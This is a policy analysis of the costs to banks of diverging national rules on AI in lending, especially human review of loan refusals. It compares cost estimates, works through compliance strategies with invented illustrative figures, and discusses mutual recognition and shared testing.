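GFMA, ASIFMA and the IRSG, all industry bodies, give no figures for the costs they describe. ASIFMA warned MAS of an "immense operational burden" from recording full details of every AI use. The IRSG, whose sponsors include the City of London Corporation, asserts that coherent rules lower compliance costs and that firms pass the saving on to customers, but it tests neither claim. All three bodies represent firms that would save money under lighter rules. Their practical complaints are specific enough to check, so they provide some evidence of where the costs arise, but none of how large the costs are.

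A larger estimate comes from a 2018 survey by the International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, which represents employers. More than 250 compliance leaders at financial institutions put the cost of divergence between countries' financial rules at 5 to 10 percent of their annual turnover, from which the sponsors derived a worldwide cost of $780 billion a year. For a bank that keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, divergence would then cost between a fifth and two fifths of its profit, which is hard to believe. The respondents were estimating from memory a cost that accountants do not record separately, and they had reason to overstate it. The survey also predates most rules on AI.

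Official estimates are more careful and cover less. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The user would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The supporting study, by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies, listed the tasks that each requirement would create and multiplied the hours by a wage. It estimated a gross total of about €29,000, or 17 percent of the system's value, including €7,764 for human oversight.

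In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used that study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS objected that the 17 percent figure applied only to high-risk systems and was a worst case, for firms that did none of the required work already. Their objection is especially strong in finance, because banks had been validating credit models for years.

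The Commission's estimate of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for oversight is the closest available figure for the cost of human review, but it is a weak guide. At €40 an hour, it covers 125 to 200 hours. Having an officer approve each of the bank's 3,000 monthly refusals takes 6,000 hours a year in one country and costs €240,000, at least thirty times the Commission's figure. The estimate is for monitoring an average system in any industry, and it dates from when the Act was still a proposal.

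Outcome-based rules also cost firms money. Before adopting the Consumer Duty, the FCA estimated that firms would spend between £688.6 million and £2.4 billion preparing for it, and £74 million to £176 million a year after that. These estimates cover the whole retail financial industry and all its products, whether or not they involve AI. The European Commission's most recent figure, from November 2025, is an estimate of savings. It expected its package of digital amendments, which included changes to the AI Act, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though it was promoting the package at the time.

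None of these figures isolates what human-review rules cost a bank, or how much more it pays because five countries' rules differ. To estimate this, banks would need to record hours of review by country and compare them with the hours they would have spent under a common rule. They could start recording the hours now.

### Three ways to comply

Firms can apply the strictest rule everywhere, build a common core with local additions, or run a separate system in each country. EY (2025), a consultancy that advises banks on compliance, thinks fragmentation pushes multinational firms towards applying the strictest rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules this way the Brussels effect, and argues that it happens when dividing a firm's operations would cost more than following the stricter rule everywhere. Skadden recommends something closer to a common core,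 with the FSB's practices as "a common global baseline" and local legal requirements on top.

The next table uses invented figures for a bank that refuses 3,000 applicants a month in each of the five countries, pays officers €40 an hour, and spends €400,000 a year on building, testing and maintaining each version of its model. Documentation that meets EU requirements costs €150,000 a year, local additions cost €40,000 per country, and a file for one country alone costs €100,000. Appeals take 75 hours of officers' time a month in each country, or €36,000 a year. The bank's lawyers take the stricter reading of Thailand's wording on human involvement, under which an officer must confirm every refusal.

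| Strategy | Models | Documents | Review staff | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | €400,000 | €150,000 | €1,380,000 | €1,930,000 |
| Common core, local additions | €400,000 | €350,000 | €420,000 | €1,170,000 |
| Separate systems | €2,000,000 | €500,000 | €312,000 | €2,812,000 |

Under the first strategy, officers in all five countries confirm every refusal and hear appeals. Under the second, everyone can appeal, but only the Thai officers confirm refusals. Under the third, the bank hears appeals only in Germany and Britain, where the law requires them (the bank does not lend in Colorado), and confirms refusals only in Thailand.

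The common core is the cheapest choice here, unless the bank refuses fewer than about 625 people a month in each country. Below that volume, the strictest rule is cheapest because its paperwork is simpler. But the strictest rule also has a hidden cost in lending, because the bank would have to drop every input that any of the five countries forbids, and reviewers who check every decision can spoil more good decisions than they correct bad ones.

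Separate systems cost about €328,000 more per country than the common core, but more accurate local models could make up the difference. The bank makes 84,000 loans a year in each country. If a default loses it €3,000, a local model pays for itself by lowering the default rate from 3 percent to 2.87 percent. Better local data could easily do that. The bank would struggle to prove it, though, because detecting so small a change takes about 264,000 loans from each model, or more than three years of lending.

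One unclear phrase in the Thai rules could be costing this bank €216,000 a year. If officers in Thailand only had to review the tenth of refusals closest to the cut-off, the Thai work would fall from €240,000 a year to €24,000, and the common core would cost nearly a fifth less. The Bank of Thailand could settle the question by publishing a paragraph on what it meant.

### What regulators could share

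Common definitions would be the cheapest remedy. GFMA wants the FSB to follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system many countries already use. It also wants the FSB to distinguish between the system, a feature inside another product, and how a firm uses it, which people often confuse. This would settle how many entries the 30 agents need, but not which uses are high-risk, since legislators deliberately differ on that.

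Common standards exist, but they are not binding. According to Orrick (2026), the June draft of the FSB's voluntary practices also aims to get supervisors to cooperate and share information across borders. Auditors can certify a bank against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization for managing AI within a firm. A certificate would show a supervisor in Singapore that a German bank has working procedures, but not whether the bank's model wrongly refuses self-employed Singaporeans.

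Under mutual recognition, one country accepts a firm's compliance with another country's rules in place of its own. This works best where both authorities want the same thing and the firm's customers are professionals, but even then it is slow. The EU and the United States took about three years to agree on recognising American clearing houses, which stand between traders in derivatives. The prospects are poor for consumer credit. The AI Act allows the EU to accept assessments from inspection bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, but providers assess their credit-scoring models internally. A Thai supervisor's approval also could not replace a German borrower's right to human review, because that right belongs to the borrower. Recognition could sensibly cover test reports and documents, but not appeals.

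Under the MAS draft of November 2025, branches and subsidiaries of foreign firms could use their parent's framework for managing AI risk, according to Mondaq. ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that this also covered global boards and committees, an inventory kept abroad, and a senior risk officer based elsewhere in the region. MAS later decided to accept existing governance structures, which should make it easier to rely on a parent's framework.

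A bank that relies on its parent's framework doesn't need its own committee or a second inventory, but the framework may have gaps that matter locally. For example, a Singapore subsidiary that copied a framework based on the April American model guidance, which leaves out generative AI, might have no rules for its language-model agent. Distance also makes local problems harder to notice. A risk officer in Hong Kong can answer MAS's questions by video, but is less likely than one in Singapore to hear that the review team there has lost half its staff.

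Sharing evidence about AI models may be the most useful remedy, and it needs no treaty. If twenty banks each spend €30,000 testing the same rented model for security flaws, invented facts and erratic answers, together they spend €600,000 to learn much the same thing. GFMA suggests that suppliers publish standard descriptions of their models and data, along with audit results and certificates, and tell customers promptly about material changes. Banks with little bargaining power have trouble getting this information now. Supervisors could also accept one format for reporting AI incidents. GFMA proposes building on the FSB's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange from April 2025. The FCA and MAS have agreed to test AI products jointly and exchange what they learn.

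A firm can reuse test results in another country only if what the test measures is the same there. A test of whether hackers can make the model reveal customer data is as valid in Thailand as in Germany. But fairness to women needs a separate test in each country, because the result depends on who applies, what they earn and how they repaid past loans.

### Why some differences are worth keeping

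Firms that ask for alignment usually want the shared rules to be flexible. If all five countries required an officer to approve every refusal, the rules would be uniform, but neither GFMA nor the IRSG would welcome them. The IRSG says an approach led by individual jurisdictions works better than hard global rules. Much of the complaint about fragmentation is therefore about strictness, which is a fair but separate subject for argument.

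Countries' rules also differ for reasons that don't show up in a firm's compliance costs. European law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and a borrower's claim to an explanation follows from that. American law on loan refusals is shaped by the history of lending discrimination, which is why Regulation B restricts what a lender may ask. A common rule would have to drop one of these concerns or impose both on people who never voted for them.

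Uniform rules can also spread a mistake across many countries, as happened with the international capital rules that let the Royal Bank of Scotland run on so little capital before 2008. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2014 that harmonised bank rules encourage banks everywhere to adopt similar strategies, so a flaw in the rules can hurt them all at once. Something similar could happen with AI if every authority prescribed the same check and the check didn't work.

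Regulators copy each other's successes. Hong Kong and Singapore started sandboxes for new products in 2016, the same year as the FCA. Regulators could learn more from the current differences over human review, because Colorado is about to require it on request, the EU has just begun to do so, and most American states leave it to the lender. To make the results comparable, lenders would have to record the same things in each place, starting with how many refused applicants ask for human review, how many refusals reviewers overturn and whether those borrowers repay. No authority in the five countries has yet asked for all three.
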